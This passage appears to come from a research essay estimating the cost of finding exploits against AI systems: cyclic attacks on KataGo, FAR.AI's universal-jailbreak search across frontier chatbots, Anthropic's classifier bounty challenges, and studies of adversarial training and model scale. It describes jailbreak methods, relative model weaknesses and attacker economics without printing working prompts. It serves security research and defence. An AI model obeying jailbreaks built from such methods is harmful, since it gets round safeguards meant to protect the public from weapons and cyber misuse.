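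This attack took 409 GPU-days of compute, or 2,632 including the 2,223 that had gone into the original cyclic program. Those totals are 73% and 467% of the compute used to build the transformer. Whether to include earlier compute also affects the figure for every other attack that started from an earlier one.

| Attack and target | Inherited GPU-days | New GPU-days | Ratio with inherited compute | Ratio without |
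|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic, KataGo 2022 | 0 | 2,223 | 10% | 10% |
| Renewed cyclic, KataGo May 2023 | 2,223 | 1,155 | 13% | 4.5% |
| Gift, KataGo December 2023 | 164 | 1,701 | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Cyclic, KataGo December 2023 | 3,378 | 1,098 | 13% | 3.3% |
| Bigger ring, KataGo May 2024 | 3,378 | 293 | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Ninth-round attacker, final network | 6,332 | 1,005 | 26% | 3.6% |
| Fresh attacker, final network | 164 | 1,237 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
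| Cyclic, transformer | 2,223 | 409 | 467% | 73% |

The last column is the right one for someone who can download the earlier attack. Inherited compute should be counted when estimating what it would take to find the exploit with no earlier attack to build on. Even then, 2,632 GPU-days is probably too high for the transformer, because most of that compute went into beating KataGo, a much stronger player. The true figure is unknown because nobody trained an attacker against the transformer from scratch.

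Tseng and colleagues point out that anyone who repeats a target's training gets a program that wins half its games against it. This sets a ceiling on how much compute an attack should need. Training a second transformer would have taken 563 GPU-days, and somewhat more training would presumably have given a clear advantage. An attack that uses 467% of the target's training compute, or even 73%, is therefore not an efficient way to beat it. The transformer experiment is good evidence that the flaw is widespread, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have exploited this network with little compute.

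### Did the price rise?

Tseng and colleagues think defending the programs made the next exploit more expensive, and *Beyond the Board* also reports that the new attacks needed more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The difference is clearest at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic program was winning almost two-thirds of its games at that level after 750 GPU-days, while the fresh attacker was winning 4% against the network from the nine rounds after 1,401 GPU-days.

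With less search, the defence seems to have helped very little. After about 500 GPU-days, the fresh attacker was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original program had against the undefended KataGo. The compute needed also fell for attackers who could build on earlier work. The three successive cyclic attacks on KataGo's official networks took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days of new training, while their win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%.

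These numbers don't give a single elasticity of exploit compute with respect to the compute used to build KataGo, because the result depends on what is counted. Between the original target and the May 2024 network, KataGo's building compute rose from 21,681 to 41,511 GPU-days. If inherited compute counts, the compute for the cyclic exploit rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, an elasticity of about 0.77. If only new training counts, it fell from 2,223 to 293, an elasticity of about −3. If inherited compute counts but the starting point is the 750 GPU-days at which the original attacking program first won at a comparable rate, the elasticity is about 2.4. The first estimate means that exploit compute grows more slowly than KataGo's building compute, and the last means that it grows faster. Nearly all of KataGo's extra compute also went to general strength, so none of the three estimates measures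 what the same compute would have achieved if its developers had used it for defence.

Defending the Go programs probably raised the cost of finding an exploit that works even when the program searches heavily, perhaps several times over for an attacker with little earlier work to build on. A research team could still afford to find one, and the publication of earlier attacks undid much of the increase.

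### Go programs since 2024

In later work on transformers, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformers. Both networks were trained on a million human games. Each then played against the original cyclic program from openings with ring-shaped groups, taken from 24 recorded games between that program and KataGo, and played every opening 30 times. The convolutional network lost to the attack 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91%.

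This result is more interesting than another patch because the mixed network improved without special training on the cyclic exploit. But Ju and colleagues tested their network only against the old attacker, not against a new one trained to beat it. KataGo's retrained networks had beaten old attackers far more thoroughly and still lost to new ones.

KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search and misreads complicated fights less often. Better play in ordinary games is a poor guide to the cost of an exploit, as the earlier networks showed. The newest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their costs apply to a version of KataGo that its developers have since replaced. They left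 out a larger network from the same month because running it would have meant reworking their software.

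## What does it cost to find a jailbreak for a leading language model?

The most useful jailbreak for an attacker is a *universal jailbreak*, which can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding one for four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The estimates for Grok and Gemini ranged from $102 to $581 in the domains where FAR.AI's automated search found a universal jailbreak. The search found none for Claude or GPT, and FAR.AI's figure of "over $14,200" for those two models is easy to misread.

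### How FAR.AI searched

For the test in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand, favouring blocks that tend to work.

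FAR.AI tested these 1,500 candidates using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least half. They then tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

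| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found (random search) | Expected cost of the first one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
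| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The expert's candidates were far more likely to be universal than the random ones. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert didn't tailor candidates to a particular model, since the same 500 were tested on all four. But the expert's candidates did best where the random ones did, so experience seems to have made the search more efficient without uncovering a different kind of weakness.

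Three automated judges decided whether each answer gave real help with the request. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judges had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. The misses affect the cost estimates more. If they were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked 90% of the time would have scored about 69%, below the 75% mark. Grok and Gemini are therefore probably somewhat cheaper to break than the table suggests. The misses matter less for the two stronger companies, because the hand check included 200 attempts on their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

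The judges checked that answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked that they were correct, so a jailbreak that produced confident, detailed but wrong answers could have passed. This is probably a small problem for flagship models, because Timm and colleagues cite recent research which found that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

### The average jailbreak and the first one

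FAR.AI published two easily confused kinds of dollar figure. One is the average cost per jailbreak, which is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search on Grok found 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58, so it cost about $3,650 altogether. For Gemini, 18 jailbreaks at an average of $278 come to about $5,000. The lowest dollar figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $24 for Grok's cyber domain, is also an average.

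An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the expected cost of the first is more relevant. For Grok's cyber domain, that is $206, nearly nine times the average. The $206 figure is higher mainly because its calculation adds a heavier reliability test and a penalty for similar jailbreaks. In a random search, you might otherwise expect the first success to cost about as much as any other.

### The formula, factor by factor

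Timm and colleagues calculate the cost of the first jailbreak as

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplicate factor

The *price per attempt* is what the model's maker charges for one request and its answer.

*Attempts per candidate* depends on how the attacker tests. To save money, the imagined attacker first gives each candidate eight attempts and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that pass get 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is about the sample needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of candidates passes, the average number of attempts is 8 + 95s.

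*Candidates tried* is the size of the pool divided by the expected number of good candidates in it, which is the sum of every candidate's probability of passing both tests. If those probabilities add up to 20 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker should expect to try 50 candidates. A candidate with a success rate below 90% adds less to the sum, and one that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests counts as only about a third of a good candidate.

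The *duplicate factor* raises the cost when the successful candidates are variations on one idea. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two candidates as the number of building blocks they share, divided by the number of distinct blocks in the pair. If two candidates have four blocks each and share two, their overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. For ten equally good jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have no blocks in common, 2.8 if every pair overlaps by 0.2, and 10 if all ten are identical.

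In Grok's chemical domain, for example, Timm and colleagues estimate a cost of $102 for an attacker who screens each candidate with eight attempts first, and $719 for one who skips the screen and runs all 103 attempts on every candidate. The other factors in the cost are almost the same for both attackers, because a jailbreak good enough to pass the full test nearly always passes the screen too. Dividing $719 by 103 gives about $7 for those other factors together. Dividing $102 by $7 gives an average of 14.6 attempts per candidate for the attacker who screens, which implies that about 7% of candidates survived the screen.

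FAR.AI doesn't publish its price per attempt, but the total spending gives a limit. The $3,650 spent on Grok paid for at least 40,000 attempts in the first stage alone (1,000 candidates on 40 requests each), so an attempt cost at most about nine cents. Suppose it was seven cents. Then the $7 represents 100 candidates, with the duplicate penalty included, and the whole calculation is

$0.07 × 14.6 × 100 ≈ $102

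The same arithmetic for Gemini's chemical domain gives 9.6 attempts per candidate and about $32 for the remaining factors. Gemini is more expensive to break either because each attempt costs more, or because good candidates are rarer or more similar to each other, or both.

The duplicate factor is the most debatable part of the formula. If 20 candidates in 1,000 work, someone who tries them in random order will go through about 50 before finding one, whether the 20 are all different or nearly the same. The factor therefore makes the result higher than this attacker's expected bill. If the factor in the Grok example was 2, the expected bill would be $51. The factor makes more sense in a measure of how exposed the model is, since its maker could block 20 versions of one idea more easily than 20 separate ideas.

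The dollar figures also depend on the screen. Removing it raises the median of Grok's five domain costs from $164 to $925, and Gemini's from $393 to $3,300. Using a screen of three attempts instead lowers Grok's median from $164 to $122, and Gemini's from $393 to $285. The models ranked in the same order at every setting FAR.AI tried, which is a good reason to trust the ranking more than the amounts.

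### Where the $14,200 comes from

When none of the tested candidates work, the formula divides by zero and the cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues instead calculate a finite lower bound, using a standard statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 0.3% of all possible candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. So if all 1,000 fail, they can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than 0.3%. An attacker would then expect to test at least 333 candidates to find one that works, and the lower bound is the cost of testing 333.

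The size of the bound therefore depends on how long FAR.AI kept searching. The same method would have given a bound of about $1,420 after 100 failed candidates and about $142,000 after 10,000, with no difference in how secure Claude and GPT were. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this type.

Even the bound seems rough. It is the same for Grok in biology as for Claude and GPT, although the three companies charge different prices, and it is the same with and without the eight-attempt screen. By the formula, dropping nearly every candidate after eight attempts instead of 103 would reduce the cost from $14,200 to about $1,100. The published figure seems to assume all 103 attempts for every candidate.

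The bound is also on the expected cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have about a one in ten chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 35 tried.

So FAR.AI's figure of "more than a hundredfold" for the gap between the models depends on a number that reflects the test as much as the models, but the gap is real. Across 1,500 candidates, Claude and GPT had no universal jailbreaks in any domain, and Grok had 448. The previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. FAR.AI also gave Grok 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear threats, ten times each and without a jailbreak, and Grok gave real help with seven of them at least once.

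### What the dollar figures leave out

These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures are a guide to relative difficulty, not absolute price. If one person on $200,000 a year spent six months building a similar toolkit, that would add $100,000 to the cost of a first jailbreak for Grok, about a thousand times the API fees. But the same toolkit works on every model, so an attacker who targets many models pays for it only once.

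These figures also leave out skilled labour. About three in four of the expert's candidates worked on Grok in at least one domain, so an attacker using them would probably spend about $10 on API fees, which is less than an hour of the expert's time would cost. The price per attempt also appears to exclude the three judging models, because FAR.AI calculates it from the target model's fees.

An attacker would also have to avoid getting caught. In the worked example, finding a jailbreak for Grok's chemical domain takes about 1,460 requests for help with chemical weapons, all sent to the company that runs the model. A company that watches for this could close the account long before the search ended. The formula has no term for lost accounts, new identities or the risk of arrest, which could easily be the largest costs of attacking a well-monitored model.

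FAR.AI's test left out adaptive search, which favours the attacker. All its candidates were fixed in advance, not adjusted in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues write that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but running them for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. In Go, KataGo's retrained networks easily beat the old attacking programs but still lost to new ones that had trained against them. The results for Claude and GPT are closer to the test against the old programs. The UK's AI Security Institute runs tests more like the one against the new programs, with experts who develop attacks against a particular model, and it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

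FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models, but in November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described the four models from July, though OpenAI and Google had newer ones by then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, covers some of the newer models. In its tests, 5.7% of attack attempts broke the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% broke those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 18 tries to succeed against Gemini and about 71 against GPT. These rates can't be converted into the cost of a universal jailbreak, because an attack that succeeds once may not work on the next request.

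### What human searchers have spent

Developers also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters, themselves language models, that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited people to attack an early version guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

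That version refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic built a lighter one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, challenging people to make it answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total attacking it. Four participants or teams got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a single universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

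Schechter's definition of cost counts failed searches, so the cost of discovery here should be based on something closer to 3,700 hours than to the winner's time. At $50 an hour, 3,700 hours comes to $185,000 for one universal jailbreak, more than three times the prize money. But this is a high estimate for an efficient attacker. Hundreds of people repeated each other's failures, many were presumably there for fun, and a few skilled people working together might have found a jailbreak in far fewer hours.

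The rewards have since risen. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a new version of its filters. In July, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions with one jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. These rewards are weak evidence about cost. If nobody claims a $25,000 reward, finding a jailbreak may cost more than that, or the people who could do it may have better-paid work or not want to sign the confidentiality agreement. If somebody does claim it, the developer learns that one person was willing to work for a chance at that sum.

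These figures are hundreds of times higher than FAR.AI's for Grok and Gemini, partly because human labor costs far more than API calls. Most of the difference is probably due to the target. Anthropic was testing a system built specifically to stop universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI's cheap search found nothing that worked against that system's successors.

### What the models cost to train

Calculating a cost ratio from these figures also requires the cost of building the model, which developers usually keep secret. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a predecessor of the Grok 4.5 model that FAR.AI tested, had cost about $490 million.

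Outside estimates like the one for Grok may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train the company's models have typically been too high. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong.

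An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might reach 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million processor-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with newer or cheaper processors would pay less, so most of the 2026 Claude models probably cost less than $140 million in final training compute, and some cost much less.

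Anthropic said that most of its Claude models in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but Claude Fable 5 may not be one of them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The figure also can't be applied to other companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

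With these caveats, the ratios are:

| Target | Discovery cost | Training cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical domain | $102 (API fees) | $490 million (estimate for Grok 4) | 0.00002% |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 (API fees) | $140 million (if it used 10²⁶ operations) | over 0.01% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters, public test | $185,000 (labour at $50 an hour) | $30 million (for "a few tens of millions") | 0.6% |

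The ratio for Grok is about one in five million. In Go, the cyclic exploit took about 10% as much compute as training KataGo, so the Grok ratio is half a million times smaller. But it leaves out part of the jailbreak's development cost, because FAR.AI recombined methods that other people had already invented, while the Go attackers trained a new program from scratch. Adding $100,000 for a toolkit would raise the Grok ratio to only 0.02%. Including all of SpaceXAI's research compute in the cost of building Grok would lower it again, perhaps by a factor of ten if the company divides its spending as OpenAI did in 2024.

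The third row is the only one for which a developer has described both the search and the training cost, and its ratio is about 30,000 times the first row's. The two ratios measure different things, but the attackers also faced different defenses.

### Model or safeguard?

It may be better to compare the cost of a jailbreak with the cost of the model's safeguards than with the cost of training the whole model. The safeguards are the training that teaches the model to refuse, the filters around it, and the people and software that watch for abuse. The cyclic exploit made KataGo fail at Go, the task it was trained for. A jailbreak defeats the safeguards, but the model can still answer questions about chemistry or programming well, which is what the attacker wants.

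No leading developer publishes what it spends on safeguards. FAR.AI says only that the strongest ones it tested took more than a year of steady investment. If, for illustration, a safeguard programme cost $10 million, the lower bound for Claude Fable 5 would be 0.14% of that, and the 3,700 hours in the public test would be worth nearly 2%. If the programme cost $1 million, those hours would be worth almost 20% of it, which is higher than the ratio for the cyclic exploit in Go.

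A safeguard also costs money every time someone uses the model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer a request, and in January 2026 that a redesigned version added only about 1%. A company that spent $5 billion a year on answering requests would pay about $1.2 billion more with the first version and $50 million more with the second. This part of the safeguard's cost grows with the number of users, unlike the attacker's cost of finding a jailbreak. Any ratio of the two costs therefore has to specify a period, and a popular model will seem cheaper to break, relative to the cost of its safeguards, than an unpopular one with identical filters. Wrongly refusing customers' requests also has a cost, though it is harder to put in dollars.

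The cost of the safeguard also can't be entirely separated from the cost of the model. Recognising a disguised request about chemical weapons requires knowledge of chemistry, so some of the training that made the model capable also made it harder to jailbreak. Anthropic also used its own language models to write the examples that trained its filters. Building the safeguard without the model would cost a developer far more than the safeguard team's budget.

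Dividing by the safeguard's cost is the better way to measure how efficient the attack was, because the safeguard is what the attacker defeated. Training cost is more informative about what the attacker gains, which is the use of an ability that nobody could build for $102. A terrorist group that could never afford to train Grok 4.5 can afford to jailbreak it, and how much SpaceXAI spent on filters makes no difference to the group.

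FAR.AI's results suggest that the price of a jailbreak depends more on safeguards than on training. All four models were flagships from companies with large computing budgets, yet two had dozens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks and two had none. Random search found more in Grok 4.5 than in its predecessor, Grok 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. If that is right, Grok's maker could make these jailbreaks much more expensive to find without spending more on training.

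## Do larger and more capable language models cost more to break?

Developers of language models tend to increase parameter count, general ability, and spending on safeguards together, so if a jailbreak for a new model costs more than one for its predecessor, any of the three could be the reason. If size or ability makes models harder to break, jailbreaks should get more expensive as models improve, whatever developers do about safety, whereas if safeguards are the cause, the cost will rise only when a developer chooses to spend more on them.

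### Size without defence

The effect of size is easiest to study in families of open models that differ in little else. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two families in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The Qwen2.5 models, which are newer and more capable, ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

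In most of the experiments, the models sorted texts into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, or positive and negative film reviews. An attack succeeded if the model classified a text correctly at first but got it wrong after the attacker added a few tokens. Even the smallest models did well on most of these tasks, so the researchers could compare models across a thousandfold range of sizes.

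The main attack is gradient-based, meaning it uses the target model's internal parameters to calculate which added tokens are most likely to cause a mistake. It improves the added text over many steps and requires a copy of the model.

Without any defence, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews but not on spam.

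The result was clearer in the one test that resembled jailbreaking, where the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. The larger models were consistently harder to break. But these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it.

### The price of querying a larger model

A larger model costs more to attack even if it is just as easy to fool. Each step of these attacks runs the target model, and running a model with twice as many parameters takes twice as many operations.

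To allow for this, Howe and colleagues measure attack compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the target. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and it takes about 6ND operations for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. D was the same for every Pythia model, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, as did the compute for each attack step. If every Pythia model needed the same number of attack steps, the elasticity of attack compute with respect to pretraining compute would be exactly 1, without any gain in robustness.

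In practice, developers often train larger models on more text. If D grows in proportion to N, a model with ten times the parameters takes 100 times as much pretraining compute but ten times as much compute per attack step, so the elasticity of compute per step with respect to pretraining compute is 0.5. Attack compute therefore falls relative to pretraining compute unless breaking the larger model takes ten times as many steps.

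The larger Pythia models took more attack steps to break than the smaller ones. The Qwen2.5 models all took roughly the same number, so the larger ones cost more to attack mostly because they cost more to run.

For every size, success rose smoothly with the attacker's spending. Howe and colleagues describe the pattern with the formula

ρ/(1 − ρ) = c·κ^a

where ρ is the probability of success, κ is the attack compute, and c and a are constants for a given model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If a is 1, an attacker with a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9, can raise it to about 18% by doubling the compute and to about 53% by using ten times as much. Larger models often had a lower value of a, which makes extra attack compute less useful. Nothing in the formula, however, gives a level of spending beyond which more compute stops helping.

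### Adversarial training and the slope below 1

Howe and colleagues then defended the models with adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary texts. They also made the attacks stronger each round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

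On the spam task, adversarial training that used only 0.001% of the target's pretraining compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of the target's pretraining compute on each email.

For the largest Pythia model, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute takes about 21 quadrillion operations, or just under a minute on one Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its rated speed. The adversarial training would take about nine minutes on the same chip, as much compute as ten attacks. After that training, an attacker at this strength would need more than ten attempts, on average, for each success, where two would have been enough before.

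These are the costs of fooling the model on a single text, because the researchers ran the attack separately on each one. A universal jailbreak would cost more to find, but the attacker could reuse it.

Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, each model size gives a line with a slope below 1. The slope is an elasticity, but with respect to defence compute instead of the total cost of building the model. If the slope were 0.5 and both sides doubled their compute, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much as before to keep the same success rate, so the success rate would rise.

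### Would defence win at larger sizes?

Despite these slopes, Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could have the advantage in the long run. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left on their chart, so attacks take more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If that continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

Part of this shift would happen even if larger models were no harder to fool. Suppose a small model has a slope of 0.5, so that an attacker must spend 1 unit to overcome 1 unit of defence and 10 units to overcome 100. Suppose also that a model 100 times as large needs the same number of training rounds for the same protection and withstands the same number of attack steps, but each round and each step costs 100 times as much. Spending 100 units on defence then gives the large model only the protection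 that 1 unit gave the small one. The attacker needs the same number of steps as against that 1 unit of defence, but they now cost 100 units instead of 1. With 100 units spent on defence in both cases, an attack therefore costs 100 units on the large model, compared with 10 on the small one.

There was probably some real improvement as well, since larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more compute that larger models still needed more in total. Adversarial training also didn't widen the gap in robustness between large and small models, though large models that started out more robust kept their lead.

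The point at which attack takes more compute than defence is also somewhat arbitrary. The chart uses the compute for a 2% chance of success on one text. If an attacker makes independent attempts on different texts, one success takes 50 times as much compute on average, which would move the crossing point a long way in the defender's favour. However, the defender only has to do adversarial training once, and an attacker only has to find a reusable exploit once. The slope is more informative than the crossing point because changing the units doesn't affect it.

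Attackers can change their method, which is a more serious problem for the extrapolation. Howe and colleagues trained the models against tokens added at the end of a text. When they moved the added tokens to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size, though they ran this test only once per model because it used so much compute. KataGo's defences failed in a similar way when attackers changed the size of the ring.

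Howe and colleagues suggest that still larger models might also generalise to the attack at the beginning of the text, but their largest adversarially trained models, with about 12 billion parameters, showed no sign of it. The chart also covers only one gradient-based attack and one kind of defence. More efficient adversarial training, or filters around the model, could improve the slope for defenders, and better attacks could worsen it. The results support the narrower conclusion that large models learn more from each example of an attack.

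### One family, three attacks

An attacker can also choose between methods, and the target model's size affects them very differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks on chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests. They used a gradient-based attack, a rewriting attack in which a second language model rephrases the request after each refusal, and a template attack that inserts the request into ready-made wordings. The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

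| Target | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Increase from smallest to largest | 20-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold |

Most of the 20-fold increase for the gradient-based attack arises because each query costs more on a larger model, so the increase is not strong evidence that size protects a model. The model names imply a 14-fold difference in size, and Ehghaghi and colleagues put it at 15-fold. Dividing 20 by 15 leaves a factor of about 1.3 for everything else, including any extra steps the attacker needed. Between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the cost rose 2.3 times, the same as the ratio of their sizes.

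The factor of 1.3 is probably a little low. Some of the compute went to the judge, which uses the same amount whatever the target's size. The larger model was also harder to break within the ten queries the researchers allowed. The gradient-based attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% of requests to the largest.

The computation needed for the template attack rose much less than the computation needed to query the target. This is probably because the judge uses the same amount of computation whatever the target's size, and the attack queries the target only once per step. The judge's exact share is unclear, because one call to it should take about 32 trillion operations, yet Ehghaghi and colleagues report only 8.2 trillion for the whole template attack on the smallest model. The template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model, compared with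 99% for the smallest. A second set of 100 requests gave nearly the same results, with computation increasing 19.8-fold for the gradient-based attack and 2.7-fold for the template attack.

These attack costs can be compared with the compute used to pretrain the models. Howe and colleagues estimate that the 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger Qwen2.5 models on 10.5 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so it would have taken about nine times as much pretraining compute. The elasticity of attack cost with respect to pretraining compute is then about 1.4 for the gradient-based attack and 0.5 for the template attack.

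Schechter defines "cost to break" by the cheapest attack, which was the template attack at every model size. By that measure, the larger model was 2.8 times as expensive to break but took nine times as much compute to build, so the ratio of breaking cost to building cost fell by about two-thirds.

An attacker using the gradient-based method may be able to avoid the cost of querying a large model by developing the attack on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and then used them against Qwen3-8B, a newer model about 16 times as large. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests in the main set and 6% in the second. More searching on the small model soon stopped helping, so this approach is a cheap way to get a few successes but is poorly suited to finding a reliable jailbreak.

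### Same size, different training

Training can change the compute needed to break a model more than size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested training's effect on Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. On the copy that had only been through pretraining, the template attack needed 9.2 trillion operations per request to break half of the requests. After the developers trained the model to imitate good answers, the attack needed 52.4 trillion. This 5.7-fold increase was about twice the effect of making Qwen2.5 15 times larger.

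Two further training stages undid much of this. The developers trained the model on people's preferences between answers, and then on tasks where a program can check the result. The computation needed for the template attack fell to 40.9 trillion operations after the first stage and 25.7 trillion after the second, while the attack's success rate within ten queries rose from 50% to 90%. Developers use these stages to make a model more useful, so here a presumably better model took less computation to break than the version before it.

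Safety training doesn't always help either. Qwen3-4B's developers trained one version further to resist harmful requests, which raised the compute needed for the template attack by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, and for the rewriting attack by 43%. But the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training covered requests in ordinary language, while gradient-based attacks produce strings that no person would write.

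The protection also varied by subject. In the safety-trained version, the most expensive category to break cost about five times as much as cybercrime, the cheapest.

None of these attacks adapted to a particular defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks broke twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported almost no successful attacks. A determined attacker would therefore pay at most the prices above.

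### From ten minutes to seven hours

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the ones that leading companies sell, and their developers spent far less on defending them. The best evidence on how the effort needed to break leading models has changed comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. One of its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model's safeguards against biological misuse. Finding one for the newer model took over seven hours.

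Training budgets can't plausibly explain a fortyfold difference in time. Even if the newer model had cost twice as much to train, the elasticity would be above 5, far higher than any found in the experiments on size. The two times also measure slightly different things. For the older model, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes are closer to a use cost. For the newer one, the expert had to invent an attack, so the time is a discovery cost.

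AISI also tested whether more capable models are more robust. It measured how often each of many models withstood attacks from a public competition and compared the results with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variance in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies (2025), who leads the AISI team that attacks models, describes the trend in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* as positive but small compared with the effect of targeted investment.

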